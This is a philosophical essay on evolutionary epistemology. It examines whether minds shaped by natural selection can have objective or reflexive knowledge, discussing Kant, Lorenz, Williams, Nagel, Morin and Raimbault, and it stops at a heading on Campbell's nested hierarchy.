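# Evolutionary Rationality: Whether Evolved Minds Can Know What Produced Them

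## Objective knowledge, cognitive structure and reflexive knowledge

Evolutionary epistemology studies knowledge as a product of evolution, or as something that itself grows by variation and selection. It is a form of naturalism, the view that knowers are wholly part of nature, and most of its practitioners add that philosophers may use science to study knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* explains, traditional philosophers assumed that an account of knowledge would beg the question if it presupposed any particular piece of knowledge, so they could not draw on science. After Darwin, John Dewey and the other American pragmatists explored the idea that if human beings are products of evolution, so are their capacities for knowing, and biology may bear on what those capacities can achieve.

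The theory of evolution applies to the brains that produced it. If natural selection shaped how human beings perceive, sort and infer, then it shaped the abilities Charles Darwin used to arrive at the theory. Some may welcome this, since biology can explain how creatures like us came to understand biology. Others may object that a mind that evolved through survival and reproduction has no obvious claim to know where it came from. Which reaction is right depends partly on what would count as objective knowledge, and philosophers disagreed about that long before Darwin.

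### Natural selection in outline

Natural selection occurs when members of a population vary, their offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others in their environment. The variation is blind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* describes mutations as copying errors in the genetic material, and an organism cannot steer them towards what it needs. If *p* is a type's share of the population, *w* its fitness (its expected reproductive success) and *w̄* the population's average fitness, the type's share in the next generation is *p* × *w* / *w̄*. Suppose that a tenth of a population has sharper eyes and leaves 1.2 offspring for every 1.0 that the rest leave. The average is 1.02, so the sharp-eyed share rises from 10% to about 11.8% in one generation, and it keeps rising for as long as the advantage lasts. The formula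 has no term for truth. A way of forming beliefs spreads if it raises *w*, and whether true beliefs raise it more than false ones is a separate question.

### Colour and the knower's contribution

A knower's cognitive structure is the set of built-in ways of perceiving, sorting and inferring that it brings to experience. For example, grass reflects light in a certain way whether or not anyone is looking, but seeing it as green takes a particular kind of eye and brain, and an animal with different eyes may see something else.

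In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the British philosopher Bernard Williams describes a surface that looks colour A to one kind of observer and colour B to another, while a third kind perceives a quality, C, that is not exactly a colour. Each observer can know what it perceives, but these three pieces of knowledge cannot be combined into knowledge that the surface is A, B and C. They could be combined if "it is A" only meant "it is A to observers like us", but Williams doubts that people mean this when they call grass green.

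So a judgement can depend on the knower's cognitive structure without being wrong. Williams accepts that people know that grass is green. He also thinks that learning how colour vision evolved should not shake anyone's confidence in ordinary colour judgements, since the explanation shows how colour perceptions are related to the physical surface. But such knowledge is not objective in the strict sense, which requires that its truth not depend on the knower's point of view or cognitive structure. The old debate is about whether all human knowledge is like colour knowledge in this respect, or only some of it.

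### Stripping the knower away

Some philosophers think that inquiry can remove the knower's contribution from at least part of what we know. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Thomas Nagel (1979) treats objectivity as a method. To understand something more objectively, a person steps back from their present view of it and forms a new conception that includes the old view and its relation to the world. The old view then counts as an appearance, which the new one can correct or confirm, and the person can repeat the process.

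Nagel describes three stages of the method in physics. People first notice that their perceptions are effects of things acting on their bodies. They then notice that the properties responsible also act on other things, and go on existing when nobody perceives them. (The light that looks green to a person on the lawn will also register on a light meter.) The true nature of those properties therefore need not resemble the way they look. In the third stage, people try to describe that nature without mentioning how it appears to any perceiver. The description leaves out colours, tastes, smells and sounds, and keeps a mathematical structure. Nagel thinks that a creature with none of our senses could understand the result if it was rational and could do mathematics. He calls the world described this way "centerless". He later called the detached standpoint "the view from nowhere", which became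 the title of his 1986 book.

Williams had arrived at a similar idea by another route, in a 1978 study of Descartes. He started from the claim that "Knowledge is of what is there anyway", whether or not anybody knows it, which John Cottingham quotes in *Pure Enquiry, the Absolute Conception, and Convergence* (2025). According to a summary in New Humanist, Williams then considered two observers who both claim to know something about the world but represent it differently. To explain how both representations can be perspectives on one reality, we need a conception of the world that includes the two observers and their representations. Williams called this the absolute conception. If we cannot form one, he argued, we have no right to say that we know what is there anyway.

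According to a well-known objection, which Williams attributes to the American philosopher Richard Rorty among others, "the world" must mean either the world as we currently describe it, full of stars, people and grass, or a world prior to any description. In the first case, saying that the world shapes our beliefs merely repeats those beliefs. In the second, there is nothing we can say about it. Williams replies that this assumes we must include either all our beliefs in our picture of the world or none of them. We can instead select the beliefs that depend least on our own perspective and its peculiarities. This would certainly exclude beliefs about what is green and probably those about grass, but much of physics may remain.

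For Williams, the selected picture gets its substance from its power to explain. It should help explain how the various perspectival views of the world are possible, and how creatures like us could have arrived at the picture itself. Williams counts evolutionary biology and the neurological sciences as real achievements in explaining how beings with our origins can understand the kind of world that science describes.

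Williams admits that this view has a difficulty. An explanation of how people came to understand physics has to mention beliefs and theories, and it may be impossible to describe those in wholly impersonal terms. Alien investigators might share our physics and still be unable to follow how humans arrived at it. Nagel sets a different limit. The physical description leaves out experience, so reality must contain more than that description does, and he expects even a broader kind of objectivity to remain incomplete. Williams noted in *A Passion for the Beyond*, his review of Nagel's 1986 book, that objectivity for Nagel is a style of understanding and not a property that some things have and others lack. Both philosophers claim that detachment captures something that owes nothing to the peculiarities of being human, though neither thinks it captures everything.

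Cottingham doubts that a follower of Darwin is entitled even to this. Descartes could say that the senses exist to keep us alive while the intellect, a gift from God, exists to find the truth. If selection produced both, they no longer have these separate purposes, and the mathematics in the absolute conception needs some other guarantee. Williams could reply, but his replies would depend on when selection favours true beliefs, which the idea of an absolute conception cannot settle by itself.

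### Kant: the knower in everything known

The classic case for the other side is Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Kant asks what must be in place for anyone to experience an object. Sensation supplies the material, such as colours, sounds and heat. But sensations come arranged side by side and one after another, and Kant argues that this arrangement is a form that the mind supplies, since it cannot itself be another sensation. For Kant, space is the form of our perception of outer things, and time is the form of all our perception, including each person's awareness of their own thoughts.

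Kant argues that space is a priori, meaning that we hold it independently of experience, and that it belongs to our way of perceiving and not to things as they are apart from us. To perceive two things as being in different places, a person must already have a representation of space, and so cannot have acquired it from such perceptions. Kant adds that we can think of space as empty but cannot represent there being no space. He also argues from the certainty of geometry. If we had learned geometry from experience, we could say only that nobody has yet found a space with more than three dimensions, whereas Kant thinks we know that space must have three. This last argument depends on whether geometry is in fact certain about the space we live in.

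The mind also contributes concepts. Kant calls the basic ones categories, and cause is the best known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* (2010) explains that we can know in advance that every event we experience will have a cause, because the mind constructs experience according to that rule. Kant compared his proposal to Copernicus's, which accounted for the apparent motion of the stars partly by the motion of the observer. But such knowledge is limited to things as they appear to us. Reality apart from how it appears, which Kant calls the thing-in-itself, remains unknown.

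Kant warns against using colour to illustrate this. Colours vary from one observer to another and nobody has an a priori representation of one, whereas there can be no outer object for us without space. His example is a rainbow in a sunny shower. In physics, it is correct to call the rainbow a mere appearance and the rain the real thing. But for Kant, the drops, their round shape and even the space in which they fall are appearances too. Nagel's three stages would take an inquirer from the rainbow to the rain, which for Kant is a move from one appearance to a more consistent one.

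Kant did not mean this as scepticism, since he held that our knowledge of objects in space is as secure as it ever was and that science is right to correct the senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism* explains that, on this view, scientific research discovers how things really are as opposed to how they look, but everything it discovers is still appearance in Kant's deeper sense. Readers dispute what that sense is. Some take appearances and things-in-themselves to be two classes of object, while others take them to be two aspects of the same objects. Kant's contemporary F. H. Jacobi complained that Kant's system needs things-in-themselves to get started but cannot keep them, because they are supposed to affect our senses, yet we are entitled to apply the concept of cause only to appearances.

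All three philosophers largely agree about colour but disagree about shape, space, time and cause. The success of science does not obviously settle the disagreement. Williams thought that theories as powerful as ours must represent in some way how the world is, but Kant can accept that they succeed and say that what they describe is appearances. It is also unclear whether we can ever strip away everything the knower contributes. Nagel's alien physicist still has to be rational and good at mathematics, and a Kantian will look for the knower's contribution in those abilities.

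Evolution also complicates Kant's position. Natural selection takes time and acts through causes on organisms in space. On Kant's terms, we therefore know it only as appearance, and it cannot explain how the mind came to have space, time and cause as its forms. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz later rejected this limit on what selection can explain and reinterpreted the forms as inherited products of selection.

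### Three senses of "reflexive"

Reflexive knowledge is knowledge whose objects include the knower or the conditions that produced the knowledge. The word "reflexive" also has wider uses, and three of them are easy to confuse in discussions of evolution.

A theory can apply to the person who holds it. Newton's law of gravitation applied to Newton, since his body and the Earth attracted each other. The law contains no representation of itself, and it does not resemble the reasoning that led Newton to it. Self-application is usually harmless, but it can cause trouble when the theory is about knowledge. Rorty suggested that we describe physics as finding what was already there simply because that makes the history of science easy to tell. Williams answers that if convenience is the only reason, everyone, including Rorty, should keep describing physics that way. Yet Rorty urges people to stop,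 and to do so he has to speak from a standpoint outside human practice, which he says nobody can occupy.

A system can also contain a representation of itself. A library catalogue may list itself among the library's books, but it does not describe the librarian who compiled it or resemble the sorting that produced it. People can represent themselves in a richer way. Nagel describes how each of us forms a general idea of a subject of experience and then recognises ourselves as one instance of it. Such a representation may still be inaccurate. Kant held that introspection shows people only how they appear to themselves.

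Finally, a structure can resemble the process that made it. Waves passing over a sandy bottom leave ripples shaped somewhat like waves, but the sand contains no theory and does not represent anything, including itself. Many products do not resemble their causes even this much. The grinding that makes a ball bearing round, for example, is not itself round.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two programmes within evolutionary epistemology, one that explains the brain and senses by natural selection and another that models the growth of ideas and scientific theories on selection. Success in the first does not justify the second, since selection may well have produced a brain that does not itself think by blind variation and selection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traditional evolutionary epistemologists held that organisms literally "re-present" the outer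 world, so that one can learn about an environment by studying what lives in it. Even if organisms do resemble their surroundings in this way, it would take another argument to show that they also resemble the process of selection that fitted them to those surroundings.

The thesis of evolutionary or "evolutive" rationality is that the structure of human thought in some way resembles natural selection. Darwin's theory applies to Darwin himself, who was an organism with ancestors, and a biologist who studies how human cognition evolved forms a representation of knowers like themselves. Neither fact establishes this resemblance.

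This leaves two questions. Can evolved knowers have objective knowledge, or does everything they know depend on the cognitive structure that selection happened to give them? And must their knowledge be reflexive, or can a creature know a great deal about the world while knowing nothing about itself or what made it? Answering one question does not settle the other. A bird might know where its nest is without knowing anything about birds, and a person might hold a detailed theory of their own mind that describes only how minds appear to creatures of their kind.

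## How natural selection could fit thought to the world before experience

Kant described what the mind brings to experience. Charles Darwin suggested how the mind came to have it in a private notebook entry dated 4 September 1838, twenty-one years before he published *On the Origin of Species*. He recorded Plato's claim that some of our ideas cannot come from experience and must date from the soul's existence before birth, then added "read monkeys for preexistence" (transcribed in Barrett, 1974). In other words, Plato may be right that some of our ideas don't come from our own experience, but we inherited them from our ancestors rather than keeping them from a former life.

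In *The Principles of Psychology* (1855), the English philosopher Herbert Spencer thought that two ideas become linked in the mind in proportion to how often the corresponding things occur together. This habit leaves a slight hereditary tendency towards the same habit, in his view, and the tendency builds up over generations. Because every creature's perceptions all involve relations of space and time, the matching links in the nervous system eventually become impossible to break, and children start life with what Kant called forms of intuition.

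Spencer's mechanism fails because offspring do not inherit the lessons their parents learned. The American psychologist William James raised another difficulty in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), which shares its title with Spencer's book. He pointed out that a cause can alter the mind without the mind learning anything about that cause. A dose of quinine, for example, can make a person's ears ring, but the person learns nothing about quinine from the ringing. James called the senses the front door to the mind and these other causes the back door. He suspected that our basic ideas of time, space and resemblance came in by the back door, as accidental variations that survived because they happened to help creatures deal with objects. This is close to Darwin's own mechanism, in which minds come to fit the world because creatures with suitable minds leave more descendants, not because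 the world imprints its order on them.

### Reason as the function of an organ

The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz worked out the Darwinian version in detail in *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* (1941), soon after taking up a chair at Königsberg, where Kant had taught. Hahlweg (1986), in *Popper versus Lorenz*, notes that Ernst Mach, Ludwig Boltzmann and others had made similar suggestions, but credits Lorenz with stating the thesis explicitly and supporting it with evidence. Hahlweg describes the forms and categories as "a priori for the individual but a posteriori for the species", where a posteriori means acquired through experience. The second half of the phrase can mislead, because only the members of a species have experiences, and their offspring do not inherit what they learn. The species has a history in which some variants left more descendants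 than others.

Lorenz's central claim is that the a priori is the functioning of an organ, the central nervous system. Biologists ask how an organ helps the species survive, what it evolved from and what physical causes make it work. Lorenz asks the same questions about our ways of perceiving and reasoning.

Lorenz's main comparison is with a horse's hoof. An unborn foal already has hooves that suit the hard ground of the steppe, though it has never stood on any ground. In ancestral herds hooves varied slightly, horses with more suitable ones tended to leave more foals, and the foals inherited the shape. The ground affected the form of the hoof by affecting which horses reproduced. Nobody concludes that the hoof makes the steppe hard, or that the foal learned about the steppe in the womb. Lorenz says the same of a fish, whose fins suit the water before it hatches. He adds that fishes, reptiles,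 birds, mammals, cephalopods and crayfish all evolved swimming organs independently, so the properties of water must explain what these organs have in common.

If brains evolved in the same way, animals whose brains led them to expect regular sequences to continue would have had an advantage, and their descendants would have this expectation without having to learn it. Such an inheritance can have almost no content. In Hahlweg's example, imprinting, a newly hatched chick inherits a tendency to treat something as its parent, but experience determines what. If the chick sees another object instead of its parents in its first hours, it will treat that object as its parent for the rest of its life, even if the object is a toy car or a man with a beard.

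Lorenz agrees with Kant, against David Hume, that people do not learn space and time from their own perceptions. But he thinks both men knew of only one way the world could shape thought, through a person's own experience. The forms of thought can exist before a person experiences anything and still have been shaped by earlier living things' encounters with the world.

Lorenz makes a similar point with the Leica, a make of camera. The camera exists before any picture it takes, determines the form of the pictures and makes them possible, so it is a priori in relation to them. But anyone who tried to write a theory of the Leica without considering that it is for photographing things, and without looking at any photographs, would make little progress. He thinks philosophers make this mistake when they study the forms of thought apart from the world that people use them to deal with. The analogy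 is imperfect because engineers can compare a photograph with the object and improve the lens accordingly, while natural selection involves no such comparison.

### Inherited working hypotheses

Lorenz concludes that space, time, cause and the other categories are "inherited working hypotheses". Like a good scientific hypothesis, they have worked in practice but may be only approximately right. He compares them to the grid of dots in a newspaper photograph, which looks fine at a glance but shows up as separate dots under a magnifying glass. Similarly, the square edges in a cross-stitched flower come from the stitching, not the flower. If one square sticks out from a straight edge, part of the flower stuck out there too, but the embroidery doesn't show whether that part filled the whole square or only a corner.

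This is why Lorenz says that evolution both shakes and raises our confidence in the laws of reason. As he reads Kant, every rational being, even an angel, would have to think by the same laws. But if those laws depend on a nervous system, a species with a different history might have had different ones. Physicists have also found that ordinary ideas of space and cause break down at the scale of atoms. But our ancestors relied on these forms of thought to survive for a very long time, which they could hardly have done if the forms had nothing to do with the world. So people have reason to think the forms are roughly right about the kinds of things their ancestors dealt with, though they can no longer be sure that they are valid everywhere.

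Lorenz applies this even to arithmetic, with less success. He compares numbers to the shovels of a dredging machine. No two shovelfuls are exactly equal, and neither are any two apples, so he thinks "two plus two equals four" is only approximately true of apples. But counting requires the apples to be distinct, not equal, so two apples and two apples make four however unlike they are. Lorenz also imagines a mind that has no concept of the number one and gauges quantities directly, as a person might judge how much water is in a rubber balloon by how taut it is. This example suggests that a creature might manage without arithmetic, but it doesn't show that arithmetic is an approximation.

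### How the limits of knowledge differ between species

For Kant, the thing-in-itself lies beyond all possible experience. Lorenz objects that this puts human beings and amoebas at the same infinite distance from it. Defining it instead as whatever humans cannot experience would make the definition of absolute reality depend on the present condition of one species, which Lorenz calls absurd. He thinks that there is one real world, that every species registers some of it, and that biologists can investigate how much.

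Before Lorenz, the Baltic German biologist Jakob von Uexküll had described how different the worlds of animals are. He used the word Umwelt for the things a particular animal can perceive and act on. His best-known example is the tick, which waits on a plant until it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, lets go, and then uses warmth to tell whether it has landed on an animal. Nothing else in the meadow is part of its Umwelt. Uexküll saw himself as extending Kant to animals, each of which lives among its own appearances. Lorenz interprets similar observations as a realist. He takes these worlds to be partial views of a single world, and holds that zoologists can compare them.

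He uses an example from microscopy to show how such comparisons could teach people about their own limits. When details are too fine for a lens to resolve, the object looks smooth and brown. Someone with only one microscope might conclude that the object had no finer structure. But if a weaker lens showed the same brown where the better lens showed detail, they would start to doubt the brown patches in the better lens too.

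Lorenz uses the water shrew to show that an animal's grasp of the world can be accurate but more limited than ours. The shrew explores new surroundings by sniffing and feeling with its whiskers, and it learns its paths by rote. Once it knows a path, it runs fast and hardly checks where it is. If someone removes an object that it usually jumps over, it loses its place and starts again from an earlier landmark. Even where two loops of the path almost touch, the shrew runs the whole way round, because it has learned the order of the places but not how far apart they are. Rats soon find the short cut. The places do follow one another in the order the shrew has learned, but humans can grasp that order and much more.

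An animal may also have an ability and not use it, as Lorenz saw in a greylag goose he kept. As a gosling it anxiously detoured to a window on its way to the stairs, and it kept up the detour for almost two years, though it gradually shortened the route. One evening Lorenz forgot to let it in until late, and it rushed past him and took the short way up. On the third step it stopped, gave a warning cry, went back down, made the detour and then climbed the stairs calmly.

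Lorenz treats causation in the same way. An animal that has often seen its keeper just before a meal begins to salivate when the keeper appears. This is useful only because events that regularly follow one another in nature usually have some causal connection. Human causal thought responds to the same regularity but goes further. Lightning always comes before thunder and yet does not cause it, since both are effects of an electrical discharge and one of them reaches us sooner. (Lorenz defines a cause as something that passes energy to its effect, which many philosophers would dispute, but the comparison does not depend on it.)

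Lorenz argues that when several species cope with the same regularity by different means, our belief in that regularity should grow, as a judge's belief does when independent witnesses roughly agree. He probably overstates the evidence. Related species inherit much of their nervous systems from common ancestors, so they are not fully independent witnesses, and a human always decides that the shrew's path and the human map concern the same thing. Lorenz admits that people are surely as blind as the shrew to many things and cannot find out how many.

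### Necessity, and whether space, time and cause are real

Kant had considered a proposal similar to Lorenz's. Kuhle and Kuhle recount in *Kants Lehre vom Apriori in ihrem Verhältnis zu Darwins Evolutionstheorie* (2003) that he asked whether a creator might have implanted our basic concepts and made them agree with the laws of nature. He called this a "preformation system" and rejected it because the concepts would then lack necessity. If they were implanted, we could say that human beings cannot help thinking of an effect as connected with its cause, but not that the two are necessarily connected. The objection still applies if natural selection replaces the creator.

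Kalinin (2019), in *Darwinism as the Missing Link in Kant's Critical Philosophy*, replies that evolution can explain a second kind of necessity alongside the logical kind. Suppose an inherited rule, "if A, then B", helps animals in 60% of cases and kills them in the other 40%. The gene for the rule may still spread if animals without it do even worse. Each animal that carries the gene will follow the rule without exception. This could explain why a creature cannot think otherwise, but Kant's complaint was that this inability is not enough.

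Lorenz prefers to give up the necessity, holding that a principle people cannot help thinking need not be absolutely valid. This is consistent, but it replaces Kant's a priori with something weaker instead of explaining it. How much this matters depends on whether people have any necessary knowledge of the kind Kant described. Mathematics is the best candidate, and James gives a reason to doubt that it records how things have tended to occur. If a hundred minds received the same sensations in a hundred different orders, they would all still rank grey between white and black, because the ranking depends on what the sensations are like and not on when or how often they came. Kuhle and Kuhle suggest that Kant failed to distinguish two sources of knowledge independent of experience, only one of which yields necessary judgements. If so, Lorenz could be right about our habit of looking for causes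 but wrong about arithmetic.

Kantians also object that Lorenz assumes what he is supposed to explain, since natural selection itself requires time, space and causes. In their view, the whole history of the hoof describes the world only as it appears to us.

Lorenz's best answer is hypothetical realism, which he adopted explicitly in a later book of 1973. Hypothetical realists believe that a world exists independently of our minds and that we can know part of it, but they hold this as a well-supported hypothesis, not a certainty. According to Kalinin, the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated the position. Campbell conceded that realism "involves presumptions going beyond the data" (quoted in Riegler 2005, *Like cats and dogs*). In its favour, the hypothesis explains why unrelated swimmers have similar organs and why inherited expectations work as often as they do. Kant thought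 that nobody could explain why we have these forms of thought and perception and no others. Lorenz offers an explanation, but it assumes a world in which selection really happened. He therefore cannot use it to prove realism to someone who doubts that assumption, which is an instance of a more general worry about circularity.

### Fit and likeness

Other critics accept that thought fits the world but deny that it therefore resembles the world. Radical constructivists hold that people build their knowledge from their own experience and can never compare it with a reality beyond experience. Their founder, Ernst von Glasersfeld, distinguishes matching from fitting in *An Introduction to Radical Constructivism* (1984). Paint matches a wall if it is the same colour, whereas a key fits a lock if it opens it, and keys of different shapes may open the same lock. Likewise, an organism's survival shows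 that its way of behaving works, but not that it pictures the world correctly. Von Glasersfeld's *The Concepts of Adaptation and Viability in a Radical Constructivist Theory of Knowledge* proposes replacing "adaptation" with "viability", because "adaptation" wrongly suggests that organisms do something to adjust themselves.

Lorenz is vulnerable here because he uses both ideas. In one paper he sometimes claims only that our categories fit reality as a foot fits the floor, and denies that they have the same form as the thing-in-itself. Elsewhere in that paper he calls them a mirror, or a simplified model of the real thing. Riegler points out that by 1973 Lorenz was describing an image inside the organism like "a photographic negative of reality". Riegler accepts calling the horse's hoof a picture of the steppe only as a metaphor, meaning that horses have solved the problem of getting around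 on it.

Evolutionary epistemologists often reply with a remark by the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, that a monkey with no realistic perception of the branch it jumped for was soon a dead monkey. Riegler thinks students of cognition should ask how the monkey learned to grasp at the right moment, and leave the existence of branches to botanists. He also denies that we need a mind-independent world to explain why nobody can wish away a closed door. In his view, a person's idea of the door and their experience of bumping into it belong to a network of ideas that has grown over a lifetime and whose parts constrain one another. This may explain why some beliefs are so hard to change, but it does not explain very well why a person who confidently expects an open doorway, and whose beliefs all fit together, can still walk into a glass door.

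Von Glasersfeld is right that fit does not guarantee likeness, but some tasks require more likeness than others. A key usually has something in common with its lock. A locksmith can work out the lengths of the pins in an ordinary pin lock from the depths of the key's cuts, but would learn much less from a bent wire that happens to open the same lock. To run its path, the water shrew needs to remember little more than the order of the turns. A monkey that jumps from many positions to many branches will often miss unless something in its nervous system varies with the distance and direction of the branch. This likeness is one of structure, which is less than a picture, and it covers only the features that affect the jump.

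### Organisms that make their environments

The hoof and the fin may also give the impression that an environment is a fixed mould into which life has to fit. The American geneticist Richard Lewontin rejected this view, and he put the disagreement into equations. Let *O* be the state of the organism and *E* the state of the environment. On the traditional view,

d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*E*),

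so organisms change in response to their environment while the environment changes by its own laws. Lewontin replaced the second equation with d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*O*, *E*), because organisms change their environments too. Beavers flood valleys, for example, and the roots of plants alter the soil they grow in. What an animal does also determines which of its surroundings matter to it. The stones under a tree belong to the environment of a thrush that breaks snail shells on them, but not to that of a woodpecker in the same tree. Here Lewontin is close to Uexküll, although he is concerned with how species evolve and not with how the world appears to them.

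Kuhle and Kuhle similarly conclude from Darwin's evidence that biologists cannot treat an inherited trait as a direct image of the natural environment. Darwin noticed that parts of South America, South Africa and Australia have similar physical conditions but very different inhabitants. Among Australia's native mammals, both the grazers and their predators are marsupials, while placental mammals fill the same roles in Africa. So an animal's basic body plan depends on its ancestry and cannot be worked out from its surroundings. The conditions that affect selection also depend on how a population is distributed and who breeds with whom.

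Lorenz could accept much of this. In 1941 he had already described experience as an exchange in which organisms and things act on each other. Lewontin's second equation also leaves limits on what organisms can make of their environment. Beavers determine where a pond will be, but they can't make a leaky dam hold water. But Lorenz has to give up the idea that a trait reflects the environment as it would have been without the organism. The hoof reflects how hard ground affects a heavy animal that runs on it. An inherited tendency to look for causes may likewise owe a lot to what mattered to creatures that could push, grasp and throw things, and it may not suit the rest of nature equally well.

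### Information about past environments

These objections do not rule out the more modest claim that an adaptation carries information about features of past environments that recurred for long enough to affect which variants left descendants. Lorenz moved towards this claim under criticism from biologists. In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman argued that no behaviour simply unfolds from within, because every trait develops through continual interaction between an organism and its surroundings. According to Browne's *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, Lorenz conceded in 1965 that no behaviour as a whole is innate. But he still wanted to know the source of the information that makes behaviour suit its environment, and he saw only two possibilities, learning by the individual and selection among its ancestors. To separate them, experimenters raise an animal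 without the experiences from which it could have learned the behaviour. A brown-headed cowbird that has never heard its species' song, for instance, still sings a reasonable approximation of it.

Browne gives the example of sticklebacks, small fish whose females normally respond to males with red bellies. In one stream system on the Olympic Peninsula, in Washington State, the fish evolved black bellies about 8,000 years ago in response to local predators. Females from these streams still picked a red male over a black one five times out of six when researchers gave them a choice. They cannot have learned this preference from the males around them, so it reflects what males looked like thousands of years ago.

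Browne argues that a female stickleback's preference for red carries information in the way that tree rings carry information about past climates. The trait is lawfully connected to its causes, so a biologist with enough background knowledge can use it to infer something about the past. The inference can go wrong, since the present use of a trait may differ from the use that made it spread. Hahlweg also distinguishes carrying information from having knowledge, using the example of sandstone cliffs, whose structure shows which way the wind blew millions of years ago but is not knowledge of the wind. Similarly, a human disposition to perceive things in space, or to look for causes, could be evidence about ancestral environments. But a person can have the disposition without knowing where it came from, just as a stickleback can prefer red without knowing what her ancestors' mates looked like.

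## The argument that evolved knowers must have reflexive knowledge

The argument that evolved knowers must have reflexive knowledge comes from Juste Raimbault's *Relating complexities for the reflexive study of complex systems* (2018), a chapter about the study of cities. Raimbault mentions old debates about whether people can have objective knowledge of the universe, independent of their cognitive structure, and contrasts this possibility with the necessity of an "evolutive rationality". His one-sentence argument is that human cognition, as a product of evolution, mirrors the complex processes that led to it, so any structure of knowledge will be reflexive.

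Raimbault credits the notion to the French geographer Denise Pumain, though he cites no work in which she sets it out. Pumain's "evolutive" theory of cities also treats them as complex systems that evolve together. Raimbault suggests only that reflexivity may have something to do with complexity, and doesn't claim to settle the old debate, which he calls "broad and vague". In the central passage he takes reflexivity to mean knowledge "of itself and its own conditions". This definition is demanding because a belief can have causes, and even bear traces of them, without being about them.

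### From complexity to reflexivity

Raimbault's second route to reflexivity starts from three things researchers call complexity. Emergence occurs when many interacting parts produce a larger pattern that follows its own rules. Computational complexity is how much work a problem takes to solve, measured for example by how quickly the number of steps grows as the problem gets bigger. Informational complexity is how much information a system contains and how the system stores it.

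All three appear in one of his examples, the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells. A live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead in the next round. Programmers have arranged cells into patterns that store information and compute, and one group used such patterns to run the video game Tetris. Others have built large blocks of cells that each behave like a single cell in a bigger Game of Life. Someone could follow the bigger game without knowing what its cells are made of.

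Raimbault argues that producing knowledge involves similar links between information, computation and emergence. People have to encode what they know and pass it on, which takes both information and computation. He also compares the growth of knowledge to the growth of an organism, in which form and function develop together, and takes this to link information with emergence. Knowledge about complex systems adds a link between computation and emergence. He concludes that such knowledge is structured like the systems it is about, and postulates that this likeness makes it reflexive to some degree. At the end of the chapter he writes, more cautiously, that reflexivity "could be necessary".

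The argument depends mostly on the postulate, which isn't obviously true. A detailed street map of London is complex and shares much of London's structure, but it contains nothing about mapmakers. Knowledge of a city is more likely to be reflexive if the knower belongs to the city and affects it. For example, a planner's forecast of where people will move may change where developers build, so the planner has to take the forecast itself into account. This is a good reason for people who study cities to think about their own role. But the reason depends on what cities contain, so it wouldn't apply to an equally complex pattern of weather on Jupiter.

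Raimbault also draws on the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Under this law, a controller must have at least as many states as the system it controls. Suppose four kinds of weather each require a different setting of the vents in a greenhouse. A controller with only two settings will get at least two kinds of weather wrong, however well someone designs it. Carlos Gershenson extended the law from the number of states to complexity. Raimbault infers that knowledge of the complex must also be complex, and thinks this strengthens the case for reflexivity.

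Ashby's law is about control, which often exists without knowledge, and vice versa. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead but cannot control it, and most cyclists can control a bicycle without knowing why it stays up. Even a controller need not know anything about itself. The greenhouse controller needs four settings, but none of them has to represent the controller, because the law concerns only the number of states, not what they represent.

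Knowledge of something complex can also be simple. The rules of the Game of Life fit into a sentence, and anyone who has read them knows something important about a system that can run Tetris. Predicting what a large pattern will do is harder, and in general requires running it. So only some knowledge of complex systems has to be complex, and neither the simple nor the complex kind has to be about the person who has it.

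### Morin's knowledge of knowledge

The last support comes from the French sociologist Edgar Morin, who wrote the 1986 book *La Connaissance de la connaissance* ("knowledge of knowledge"). Raimbault takes from him the idea that studying how we know is central to thinking about complex things. This is good advice, but people would hardly need it if all their knowledge were already reflexive.

Morin also had a theory of how minds came to correspond to the world, which Solana Ruiz (1997), in *Cerebro, espíritu, conocimiento y psiquismo*, summarises. Morin thinks that even a single cell "computes" both itself and its surroundings. It has a selfish reason to be objective about those surroundings, because a mistake could kill it. Animals that had to move around to find food then developed networks of nerves between their senses and their muscles, and these networks grew into brains. In the process,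 Morin supposes, brains took in the principles by which the world around them is organised. He notes that an embryo's nervous system grows from its outer layer, which also produces the skin. (This is weak evidence about knowledge, since hair and nails come from the same layer.)

Morin's conclusion is almost the opposite of Raimbault's. He argues that if the principles that organise our thinking correspond to those that organise the world, then objective knowledge is possible and can capture something of external reality. He adds that knowledge always translates reality rather than simply reflecting it, and that people can never remove all uncertainty from their knowledge.

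Morin is right not to treat reflexive and objective knowledge as incompatible. A person who knows their own blood group knows something about themselves, but its truth doesn't depend on their point of view or on how their mind works. If Raimbault's argument succeeded, it would show that our knowledge is always partly about us. It would take a further argument to show that this knowledge is true only from our point of view.

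### The environment and the process of selection

Morin claims that brains take in the organisation of the world around them, while Raimbault claims that they mirror "the complex processes that led to" their emergence. The evidence for Morin's claim is much better. *Evolution as a Cognition Process* (Wuketits, 1986) reproduces a table by the German philosopher Gerhard Vollmer that lists ways in which the eye suits its surroundings. The retina is sensitive to wavelengths at which sunlight is strongest and which the atmosphere lets through. A mixture of all these wavelengths looks white, which is useful because only departures from ordinary daylight are worth noticing. A receptor can respond to a single photon, but a person sees light only when several neighbouring receptors respond together, which screens out random misfires.

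These features fit facts about sunlight, the air and the noise in the eye's cells. None of them resembles mutation, inheritance or a difference in the number of offspring. Lorenz's comparison with the horse's hoof has the same limit, since the hoof suits the steppe but does not resemble a herd in which some horses have more foals than others.

An organism might still carry information about the process that made it, as tree rings do about past climates, without resembling that process. We have to look at how thinking works to find out whether it resembles natural selection.

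### Campbell's nested hierarchy

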